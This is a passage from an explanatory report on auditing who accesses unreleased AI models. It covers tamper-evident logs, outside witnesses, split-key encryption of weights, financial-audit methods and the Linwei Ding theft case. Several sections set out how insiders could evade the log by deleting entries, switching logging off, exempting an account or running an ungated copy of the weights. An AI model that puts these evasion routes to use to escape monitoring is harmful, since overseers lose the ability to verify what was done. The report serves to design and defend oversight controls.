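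Firms had complained that non-erasable systems were expensive and served no business purpose. Regulators rarely used them, because a firm's everyday systems were easier to search. SEC staff would ask for the non-erasable copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record.

An outside organisation that holds a broker-dealer's records must normally promise to hand them over to regulators. Cloud companies objected that they only owned the servers, while the broker-dealer controlled the records. They can now promise instead to help regulators get access as far as they are able, and not to obstruct them.

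An AI company could copy the stricter version of this rule. Non-erasable storage would stop the helper from deleting the entry, provided the company's administrators couldn't change the storage settings. A third party with direct access could produce the log if the company refused to, but they would be opening the company's own record rather than keeping a separate one. The executive option would be a poor choice for an access log, because an auditor may need to check senior executives' own use of the models.

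If a broker left a trade out of its records, regulators could also discover the omission by checking the other party's records. An internal session at an AI company has no other party whose records they could check.

### Proposals for AI systems

Researchers proposed several tamper-evident logs for AI in 2026, mainly to record what AI agents did or how AI contributed to a decision. *Right to History* (2026) proposes recording agents' actions in a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that records the steps of AI-assisted work in a hash chain, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence.

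*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines such a log with hardware attestation. A processor signs a statement identifying the model, scoring rules and prompt it loaded, along with hashes of the application and the result. The statement goes into a public-style log. An outsider could check that the funding agency used the approved model and did not change the result afterwards.

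These designs differ in how outsiders would get the summaries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy. If the blockchain is public, everyone can see the same summary. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on whether a system can recover a recorded decision after acknowledging it. Its prototype has no public service and no gossip, in which outsiders compare the summaries they receive, so they would need another way to check that the operator had shown them all the same log.

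In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that their highest level of audit, which includes tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure, was infeasible at the time. Logging staff sessions with one unreleased model would be a much smaller project, and the necessary techniques are well established. Making sure that the log included every session would be harder.

### Deletion compared with switching off the log

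Suppose the server logs the engineer's session at 2:05, the company sends the root of the hash tree to an auditor at 2:10, and the helper deletes the entry at 5:00. If the helper leaves the tree alone, it will still contain the hash of the missing entry. If the helper rebuilds the tree without the entry, the root will no longer match the auditor's copy.

The auditor can notice this without relying on a lucky sample. An ordinary computer can recalculate the root of a log with a million entries in seconds, and a single missing entry will change the result. The check requires the entries themselves, because a list of their hashes would still give the right root after the helper had erased the text.

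If the auditor also had a root from 2:00, it could tell that the missing entry was logged between 2:00 and 2:10, but it could not read the entry. The company might blame a disk failure, perhaps truthfully. Keeping copies in several places would make that explanation less plausible. If a backup of the entry was found later, the auditor could check it against the 2:10 root to confirm that it was genuine.

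If the helper switches off logging at 1:55 and turns it back on at 3:00, the session never enters the log. Every inclusion and consistency proof still verifies, because nobody has altered or deleted an entry. The auditor would get the same results as on a night with no session.

An hour without log entries would look odd on a busy server. The company could make such gaps easier to spot by having the server write an entry every minute, even when nobody is using it. But if the helper exempted only the engineer's account from logging, other people's sessions would still produce entries during that hour. A Merkle tree would not have recovered Anthropic's contractor chats, because they weren't logged.

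A tree can't correct false entries either. If the server recorded the engineer's session under a colleague's name, the log would preserve the wrong name.

In Certificate Transparency, browsers guard against missing log entries by refusing certificates that lack a timestamp from a log. An AI company's model server will answer unlogged prompts unless someone builds it to refuse them, and the people who configure that server work for the company.

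## Could an outside witness be placed where access happens?

An AI company could arrange its systems so that nobody can open a sensitive model until an outsider, called a placed witness, has seen or approved the request. A bank makes a good confirming party because no payment from an account can happen without it. Similarly, no session through this route to the model could happen without the witness, so the witness's own record of that route would be complete. An auditor could compare that record with the company's access log, and the engineer's helper could delete the company's entry but not the witness's.

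The evaluators now inside OpenAI and Anthropic study models and records, but staff do not have to go through them to reach a model. The closest precedents for an outside witness at the point of access come from counter-terrorism and social media.

### Overseers of the US Treasury's searches

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering Swift, a network that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data for tracing terrorists' money. In 2010 Swift began keeping some of its messages only outside the United States, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the European Union to keep obtaining them. Under that agreement, outside overseers review the searches that analysts run in the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP). The European Commission appoints one overseer and Swift supplies the others.

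An analyst has to enter evidence linking the subject of a search to terrorism, or the system will not run it. The overseers can watch searches live, ask for more justification and block any search. The log holds the analyst's identity, the time, the search terms and the justification. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives figures for the three years to November 2021:

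| | Searches | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run by analysts and verified by overseers | 29,807 | 100% |
| Queried by overseers | 697 | 2.3% |
| Stopped while the analyst was searching | 22 | 0.07% |
| Blocked in a later review | 92 | 0.3% |

About half of the 114 stopped or blocked searches had terms that were too broad, a misspelt name, or an account number with two digits swapped. The rest had too weak a link to terrorism. The overseers checked most searches as they happened and all of them within one working day. The Treasury passed on no results until they had finished checking.

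The volume was about 40 searches per working day, which a few people can review. A handful of testers might open a similar number of sessions with one unreleased model. But all the internal use of an AI company's models would be far too much for people to check session by session.

The Treasury still runs the search system and keeps its logs, so the overseers depend on that system to show them every search. Swift also pays independent auditors to test the system's controls. Even a witness who is present can miss something. When the auditors watched the Treasury copy raw data to new storage, they missed messages that the copying left behind, and the Treasury kept those messages beyond the five-year limit. The Treasury discovered this itself in September 2020 and told the auditors, who then watched it delete the data.

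The overseers also can't vouch for anything outside the programme. In 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had tapped Swift's network, the EU held formal consultations with the Treasury. The Treasury assured the EU that the US government had not collected Swift's European data except as the agreement allowed. The EU relies on the Treasury's word for this, even though the Treasury is the party under review. The Treasury repeated the assurance for the 2022 review.

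Europol, the EU's police agency, is another gatekeeper in the same programme. It must approve each of the Treasury's requests for a new batch of data, which usually come once a month. It received 33 requests in the three years and has never found one that failed to meet the agreement's conditions. The requests may all have been sound, but Europol also receives almost half the leads the searches produce, so it has a reason to want the transfers to continue.

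### Oracle and TikTok

TikTok gave a similar role to the cloud company Oracle. US officials feared that China's government could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. In 2022 TikTok said it was developing data management protocols that Oracle would "audit and manage", according to ITPro's *Oracle to act as US data auditor for TikTok*. Under the wider plan, Project Texas, Oracle would have hosted US users' data in the United States and inspected TikTok's code. The plan would also have set up an independent board and let US officials examine the code.

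Congress was not satisfied, and in 2024 it passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's US business. When TikTok challenged the law, the government told the courts that Project Texas would still let some US data reach China and leave ByteDance's executives with influence over the US business. It also argued that it could not adequately check whether ByteDance was complying. TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, and Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

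That objection applies only partly to an access log, because recording who opened a model and when is much easier than finding a hidden function in two billion lines of code. But a witness that also has to approve the software on a model server faces a smaller version of Oracle's task.

Oracle kept its role after the sale. Fortune (2026) reports that under the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance keeps just under 20% of the US venture, while Oracle and two other investors hold 15% each. The venture's announcement, published by Silver Lake, one of those investors, says the recommendation algorithm will sit in Oracle's US cloud and that Oracle will help review the source code. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, adds that Oracle will control access to the systems behind recommendations and moderation.

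Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. In a letter to Oracle's chief executives on 29 May, US Senator Markey (2026) complained that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. He asked whether Oracle's employees will review any source code at all, and questioned whether a review would catch malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch, given that the venture still licenses its algorithm from ByteDance.

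Oracle is a weaker witness than the TFTP's overseers. It owns part of the business it watches and is paid to host it, so it could lose money by reporting a problem. The TFTP's reviews also include the number of searches the overseers stopped, which gives readers some idea of how often they intervene.

### A model that needs two keys

Cryptography could make it impossible to open a model without the witness. The company would encrypt the weights and split the key with the witness, so that the files were useless without both parts.

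Suppose the witness and the company split a two-digit key, 37. The witness gets a random number, 81, and the company gets 56, because 81 + 56 = 137 and the last two digits are 37. Neither can work out the key from its own number alone, since every key from 00 to 99 is still possible. Real keys are far longer, but they can be split the same way.

For the engineer's session at two in the morning, the process could go like this:

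1. The engineer asks to open the unreleased model. The request goes to the witness as well as to the company's permission service, with the engineer's account, the model's name and the time.
2. The witness records the request on its own computers.
3. The model server sends the witness a hardware attestation. The witness compares the reported software with the version it has approved.
4. If they match, the witness sends its share of the key, encrypted so that only the server's protected memory can read it. The server combines the two shares and decrypts the weights there.
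5. When the session ends, the server erases the key and the decrypted weights.

The helper later deletes the company's log entry. When an auditor asks the witness for that night's sessions, the witness lists 41, but the company's log has 40. The auditor knows which session is missing from the log, and even the chief executive can't order the witness to delete its record of that session.

This version has a practical flaw, because companies normally leave a large model loaded. If the server had fetched the key at six in the evening, the witness would have a record of the fetch but nothing about the engineer.

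The witness could close this gap by releasing the key only to a model server that requests a signed permission from the witness before each new session and rejects prompts without one. The key would then mainly stop the company from running the model on any other software.

That works only if nobody at the company can change the server's software after the check. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup that uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Its operating system has no keyboard, screen or remote login, because an administrator who could log in could alter the code after the chip had signed a hash of it. The software must also come from public source code that always builds into an identical file, so that anyone can rebuild it and check that the signed hash matches the code they have read.

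The witness would probably have approved the engineer's request, since the engineer had permission to test the model, but it would have no record of what the engineer asked the model. The server could send the witness a hash of the transcript when the session ended, so that the auditor could tell if the company later substituted a harmless one. If the transcript had disappeared, the auditor would still know which account had accessed which model and when, and would have good reason to question the engineer.

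Staff could approve each request with a personal security key they had registered directly with the witness, so the witness would not have to rely on the company's sign-in system for the account name.

### Has anyone built this for model weights?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general idea under the name shared model governance, in which several parties control a model and nobody can train or run it unless all of them agree. The paper covers three ways to do this.

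In model splitting, each party holds some of the weights. A company that trained the whole model would first have to destroy its complete copies. A second group of methods runs the model while it is encrypted or divided into secret shares, so no single party sees the weights. In 2024 even the best versions made models about 100 times slower. The third method uses protected hardware, as in the example above. Reuel and colleagues described it as hypothetical at the time.

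Engineers have since built most of the parts. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a file format that encrypts model weights so that using them requires a key from a separate service. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how such a service can release the key only to approved software on approved hardware. Key splitting also works. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes three sites that fitted a small statistical model while each held one share of a key, so they could decrypt results only together. The results differed from those of the unencrypted version by less than two trillionths.

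But these systems mostly protect a model's owner from other people. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the owner decides who gets the key, and the protection is against whoever runs the computers. A demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security also protects the owner. In it, an organisation lends out a powerful model without revealing the weights and receives reliable figures on how much computing the borrower uses. An access audit would instead need an outsider to monitor the owner.

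The test that Trask and colleagues describe comes closest to joint control of a leading company's model. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it on 27 August. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions. The weights and the questions went into an enclave on an NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud. Code ran only if both sides approved it, and whoever set up the enclave had only one extra power, to switch it off. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or the answers.

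The evaluators could therefore veto the use of a proprietary model, but only the copy in that enclave and only during the test. Google's staff could still use every other copy. There seems to be no published case of an outsider holding part of the key to a model that a company's employees use every day.

### Delay, secrets and power

Waiting for a witness could slow research. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent nearly all the rest writing the code and agreeing on it. If each of 40 sessions a day needed 27 minutes for writing and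 agreeing on code, that work would total 18 hours a day.

The witness's computer could approve most sessions in a second or so because the requests are routine, leaving its staff to look at unusual ones. The protected hardware itself slows the work by less than 5%, according to both papers. Reviewers in the TFTP check many requests afterwards, but the Treasury can hold back the results until they finish, whereas an AI company can't take back an answer that an engineer has already read.

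The witness also has to be available at all hours. A flood once forced the TFTP's overseers out of their office, and the Treasury took up to a day to find them another. A company fighting a cyberattack at night couldn't wait that long for access to its own model. It could appoint two witnesses and split the key so that either could supply the missing share, but an auditor would then have to collect both witnesses' records.

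Companies would also worry about their secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of sessions, because it shows which unreleased models exist and who works on them. The witness does not need the prompts or the weights, and the company could replace employees' names with code numbers and explain them only to an auditor. The TFTP's overseers handle far more sensitive material under US security clearances.

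The software on the model server is harder to keep secret from the witness, because the witness has to know what it is approving. In the Gemini tests, a party could redact parts of its code if the enclave restricted those parts to a list of operations that couldn't send data out. A company could use the same method to hide how its model works while leaving the session check visible.

An outside witness holding part of the key would attract hackers. *CryptoTensors* assumes that the key service is secure. A thief who broke into the witness's systems would get a record of who uses the company's most sensitive models, and could lock the company out by destroying the witness's share of the key. But that share alone would not decrypt anything, so a thief would have to break into two organisations instead of one to steal the weights from storage. On balance, the arrangement might make theft harder.

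Companies would probably resist giving an outsider a veto most of all. A witness could delay a rival's research, demand higher fees or come under pressure from a government. The company could reduce this risk by giving the witness a duty to record access but no right to refuse it. The witness would release its share for every properly completed request, much as a notary witnesses a signature without judging the contract. It could not block the engineer's access, but an auditor who wants a complete list of sessions doesn't need it to.

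A witness without a veto also has less to gain from being lenient. It would still need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Swift's overseers are a useful model because neither Swift nor the European Commission works for the Treasury.

### Ways around the gate

The largest weakness is that the witness's record covers only sessions that go through the gate. If another, unencrypted copy of the weights exists, the engineer can load it on an ordinary server and the witness will have no record of it.

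A company is likely to hold copies of a model's weights from before any outside witness is involved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. Training also produces a series of saved versions, any of which may be nearly as capable as the final one.

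*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses the same problem in the context of treaties. Monitoring a model's use works only if it covers every running copy, so the paper suggests keeping the weights in a few data centres. Outsiders would have to be able to verify that those sites were secure against insiders. Protection against the most capable governments could take many years, but an auditor worried about one engineer could accept weaker protection.

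The TFTP deals with this by isolating its data on a separate system with no connection to other databases, and staff may copy the data only for disaster recovery. An AI company could do the same for one especially dangerous model, such as a version without safeguards that only a few testers need. It could make that version inside the protected system, encrypt it at once, and have the witness present when staff delete any earlier copies. Doing this for every model under development would be much harder, since researchers constantly copy and modify them.

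Even then, an observer can miss a copy while watching for it, as the Treasury's forgotten data show. A lone engineer would have few chances to make one. An executive could order staff to keep a copy or build a server outside the gate, but everyone who helped would then have to stay silent.

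## What can an auditor do when no outsider can confirm?

An auditor who can't confirm an access log with an outsider can still test the company's own evidence. They can examine the controls over the log, copy data straight from the systems that hold it, compare records kept by different teams, and interview staff. A lone engineer would struggle to hide a false record from all of these checks. If the auditor still lacks good evidence that the log is complete, they can only limit their opinion or decline to give one.

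### What financial auditors do instead

When no outsider can confirm an item, the alternative procedures under PCAOB rules depend on the type of item. For a supplier's bill, the auditor might read the supplier's letters or check what the company later paid. For the terms of a deal, the auditor might read the signed contract and talk to the banks, guarantors or lawyers involved. The auditor also has to reconsider the risk of fraud.

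Most of these procedures still depend indirectly on an outsider. The rules in PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which covers audit evidence in general, are more useful for an access log. They don't bind anyone who audits one, but the auditor can use the same methods. Under the standard, an auditor who relies on information that the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The information must also be detailed enough for the purpose. An accurate daily total of sessions, for example, would not show who used an unreleased model. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so extra entries from a doctored log would not help.

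A recent amendment covers outside records that reach the auditor through the company in electronic form. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor has to find out where the record came from and how the company handled it, then either test the record for changes or test the controls over it. PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) describes a company that receives a daily feed of customers' payments from a bank and converts it for its accounting system. The auditor can compare a selection of payments with the bank's statements, or test the controls over the feed.

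An AI company's copy of its sign-in records is much like that bank feed. The company's administrators may be able to edit it, so an auditor should compare it with the sign-in provider's original before the original expires. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip separate testing if there is at most a remote chance that changes have made a record unreliable. That seems reasonable for many small supplier invoices, but it would be hard to justify in an access audit, where the people who can edit the copy may be the people under suspicion.

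### Testing the log and its controls

In the simplest test, the auditor watches a tester open the unreleased model and checks that an entry appears in the log. But this test covers only the time when the auditor is present, and people may behave differently when watched. The engineer in the test case, for example, would not misuse the model in front of an auditor.

In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a check that staff normally carry out. Suppose that every month the security team compares the list of people allowed to use an unreleased model with the list of current testers. The auditor could redo March's comparison from the original data. This would probably expose a team that had signed off the list without reading it.

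Auditors also test the general controls over a computer system, such as who holds administrator rights and who can change the software. For an access log, the auditor needs to know who can delete an entry, who can exempt an account from logging, and whether either action leaves a record that the same person can't erase. The auditor could ask an administrator to delete a dummy entry and see whether the security team gets an alert. If nobody notices, the engineer's helper could also have deleted an entry unnoticed. The test can't show whether the helper did.

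The auditor could also create some access events by opening 60 sessions at odd hours, without warning the team that runs the log, and later looking for all 60 entries. This would give the auditor a list of real events that the company did not write. The test would probably expose a log that was losing 5% of its sessions at random, but not a helper who deletes only the engineer's entry.

How the auditor gets the data also matters, because whoever prepares a company's report chooses its filters. Gomez and colleagues point out that METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied mainly on answers to a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. METR has since gained employee-like access at Anthropic.

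An auditor with read-only access can search both the database where the model server writes its log entries and the backups. If the company backs up the log at four in the morning and the helper deletes an entry at five, the entry will be in the backup but not in the live log. A computer can compare the two in full.

### Matching records from different teams

Even if no backup exists, a session missing from the access log may have left traces in systems that other teams run. The auditor can search those systems for these traces.

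| Record | Who usually runs it | What it could show in the test case | Who would have to help hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building badges | Site security | The engineer came in at 1:30 a.m., but the log shows no work | Someone who can edit badge records, unless the engineer worked from home |
| Payroll and leave | Personnel department | The engineer was on leave or claimed pay for night work | Someone in personnel, or nobody if the engineer claimed nothing |
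| Network traffic | Network team | The engineer's laptop was connected to the model's server from 2:05 to 2:30 | A network administrator |
| Change tickets (written requests to alter a system) | The engineers who run the servers | Someone changed the logging settings without a request | Whoever approves the tickets |

Network traffic is the most useful of these because it can link a laptop to a server at a particular time. This works only if the company keeps detailed traffic records and the unreleased model has its own server address. If the two models share an address, the engineer could have been using the released one.

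Badge and leave records are better for catching impostors. If the log shows a session by someone who was on holiday, another person may have used the account. In the test case, the engineer used their own account, so these records would at most give the auditor a reason to ask about that night.

Mismatches often have innocent causes. Two people may walk through a door on one badge, or a laptop may reconnect to a server automatically. AS 1105 requires auditors to resolve conflicts between sources and consider how they affect the rest of the audit. With about 40 sessions a day on one model, a small team could investigate every mismatch.

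The auditor should take each record from the system that created it. If the company copies its badge, network and sign-in records into one central store, an administrator of that store could remove the engineer from all of them. An auditor who compared only those copies would be relying on that administrator's honesty.

If the systems are separate, the engineer would probably need help from both the network team and whoever can edit the log. But helpers don't always know what they are hiding, as a case at Google shows.

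### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google already checked some of its access records against each other. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), it collected the times and places of badge scans and the internet addresses of employees' logins, and its systems were meant to alert staff if an employee's badge scan and login came from different places.

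In December 2023 Ding was in China, where he had founded a start-up. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* alleges that he let another employee scan his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work in the United States. According to The Wire China, that employee, an intern, testified at his trial that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money, and that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google called staff back to the office. Google failed to notice that his badge and laptop were in different countries.

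An auditor testing whether the badge entries were genuine could have traced them to real scans at a door, even though someone other than the badge's owner had made those scans.

Google came close to catching Ding on 8 December, after its security team noticed that he had uploaded some files. An investigator questioned him by video at 1 a.m. China time. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case, by which time Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

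Later that month, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. The presentation, on 24 November, contradicted what he had told the investigator, though it did not prove where he was on the days of the badge scans. Google locked his laptop and found the earlier uploads in its own logs. Its investigators also watched camera footage from the entrance and saw the other employee scanning the badge.

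Google already had most of the evidence. But one of its systems recorded about 3 trillion data points a day, and Ding had pasted text into a notes app in a way that removed the labels another system checked for. With the outside tip, investigators knew whose records to examine.

The morning after the tip, Ding deleted thousands of files from his laptop, and Google's logs recorded the deletions. In the test case, the helper can edit the log, so investigators following up a similar tip might find an empty log.

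A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to benefit China's government or knew he would, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His sentence was one year minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

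### Interviews and whistleblowers

Ding's answers to the investigator illustrate why interviews with company staff are not sufficient evidence on their own under AS 1105. Documents about procedures have a similar weakness. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for handling incidents but left known software flaws unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

Interviews are more useful once the auditor has a record that needs explaining. Staff can simply say no when asked whether anyone has misused the model. But if the auditor asks who was connected to the server at 2:05 on 14 March, and questions the engineer, the engineer's manager and a network administrator separately, their answers may conflict.

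In their work on verifying treaties, Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways to check compliance. Both are relatively simple and have precedents, but their effectiveness is unclear. Interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie, and whistleblower programmes on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Suppose an executive needs ten people to conceal a secret use of a model, and each has a 10% chance of telling an auditor. If they decide independently, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten stay silent, and so about a 65% chance that at least one tells. With only two people, as in the test case, the chance that at least one tells is 19%. Even that is probably too high, because the engineer and the helper would each be confessing to their own part.

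The ten people are unlikely to decide independently. They answer to the same boss, may own shares in the same company, and probably got the job because the executive trusted them. Each may also be waiting for someone else to go first. Suppose the company is equally likely to have an open culture, where each person has a 19% chance of speaking, or a fearful one, where the chance is 1%. Each person's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 49%. If all ten would always make the same choice, that chance is only 10%.

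Staff might be more willing to speak in private conversations with an auditor, but companies can discourage them. Baker and colleagues cite reporting from 2024 that AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers. A tip may come from someone outside the conspiracy, as seems to have happened with Ding, but Ding had spoken at a public event. Few people could learn about a private session with a model at two in the morning.

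### Limited and withheld opinions

If a financial auditor still can't get enough evidence about something important, PCAOB rules require the auditor to consider how this affects the opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, usually because the missing evidence could affect too much of the accounts. Neither means the auditor has found a false figure. An auditor with evidence that the accounts as a whole are seriously wrong gives an adverse opinion instead.

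An auditor of access records could limit an opinion in the same way:

> We compared the access log for the unreleased model with network records from January to June and resolved every difference. In our opinion, the recorded sessions took place. We could not obtain evidence from outside the company that the log includes every session, and we give no opinion on whether it does.

Accountants who write SOC 2 reports can qualify or withhold their opinions, but newer kinds of AI audit seem to have no agreed equivalent. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as out of date once a key assumption no longer holds. These would be useful additions, but an assurance level describes the audit as a whole, so a reader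 could know that the level was low without learning that the auditor could not test whether the access log was complete.

Some evaluators, including Apollo Research and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, have disclosed such limits anyway. Without a common standard, each evaluator decides whether to mention a limit and how prominently. In finance, a disclaimer matters because investors and lenders may refuse to rely on the accounts. An AI company that received a disclaimer about its access log might face few consequences unless a regulator, insurer or customer had asked for a clean opinion.
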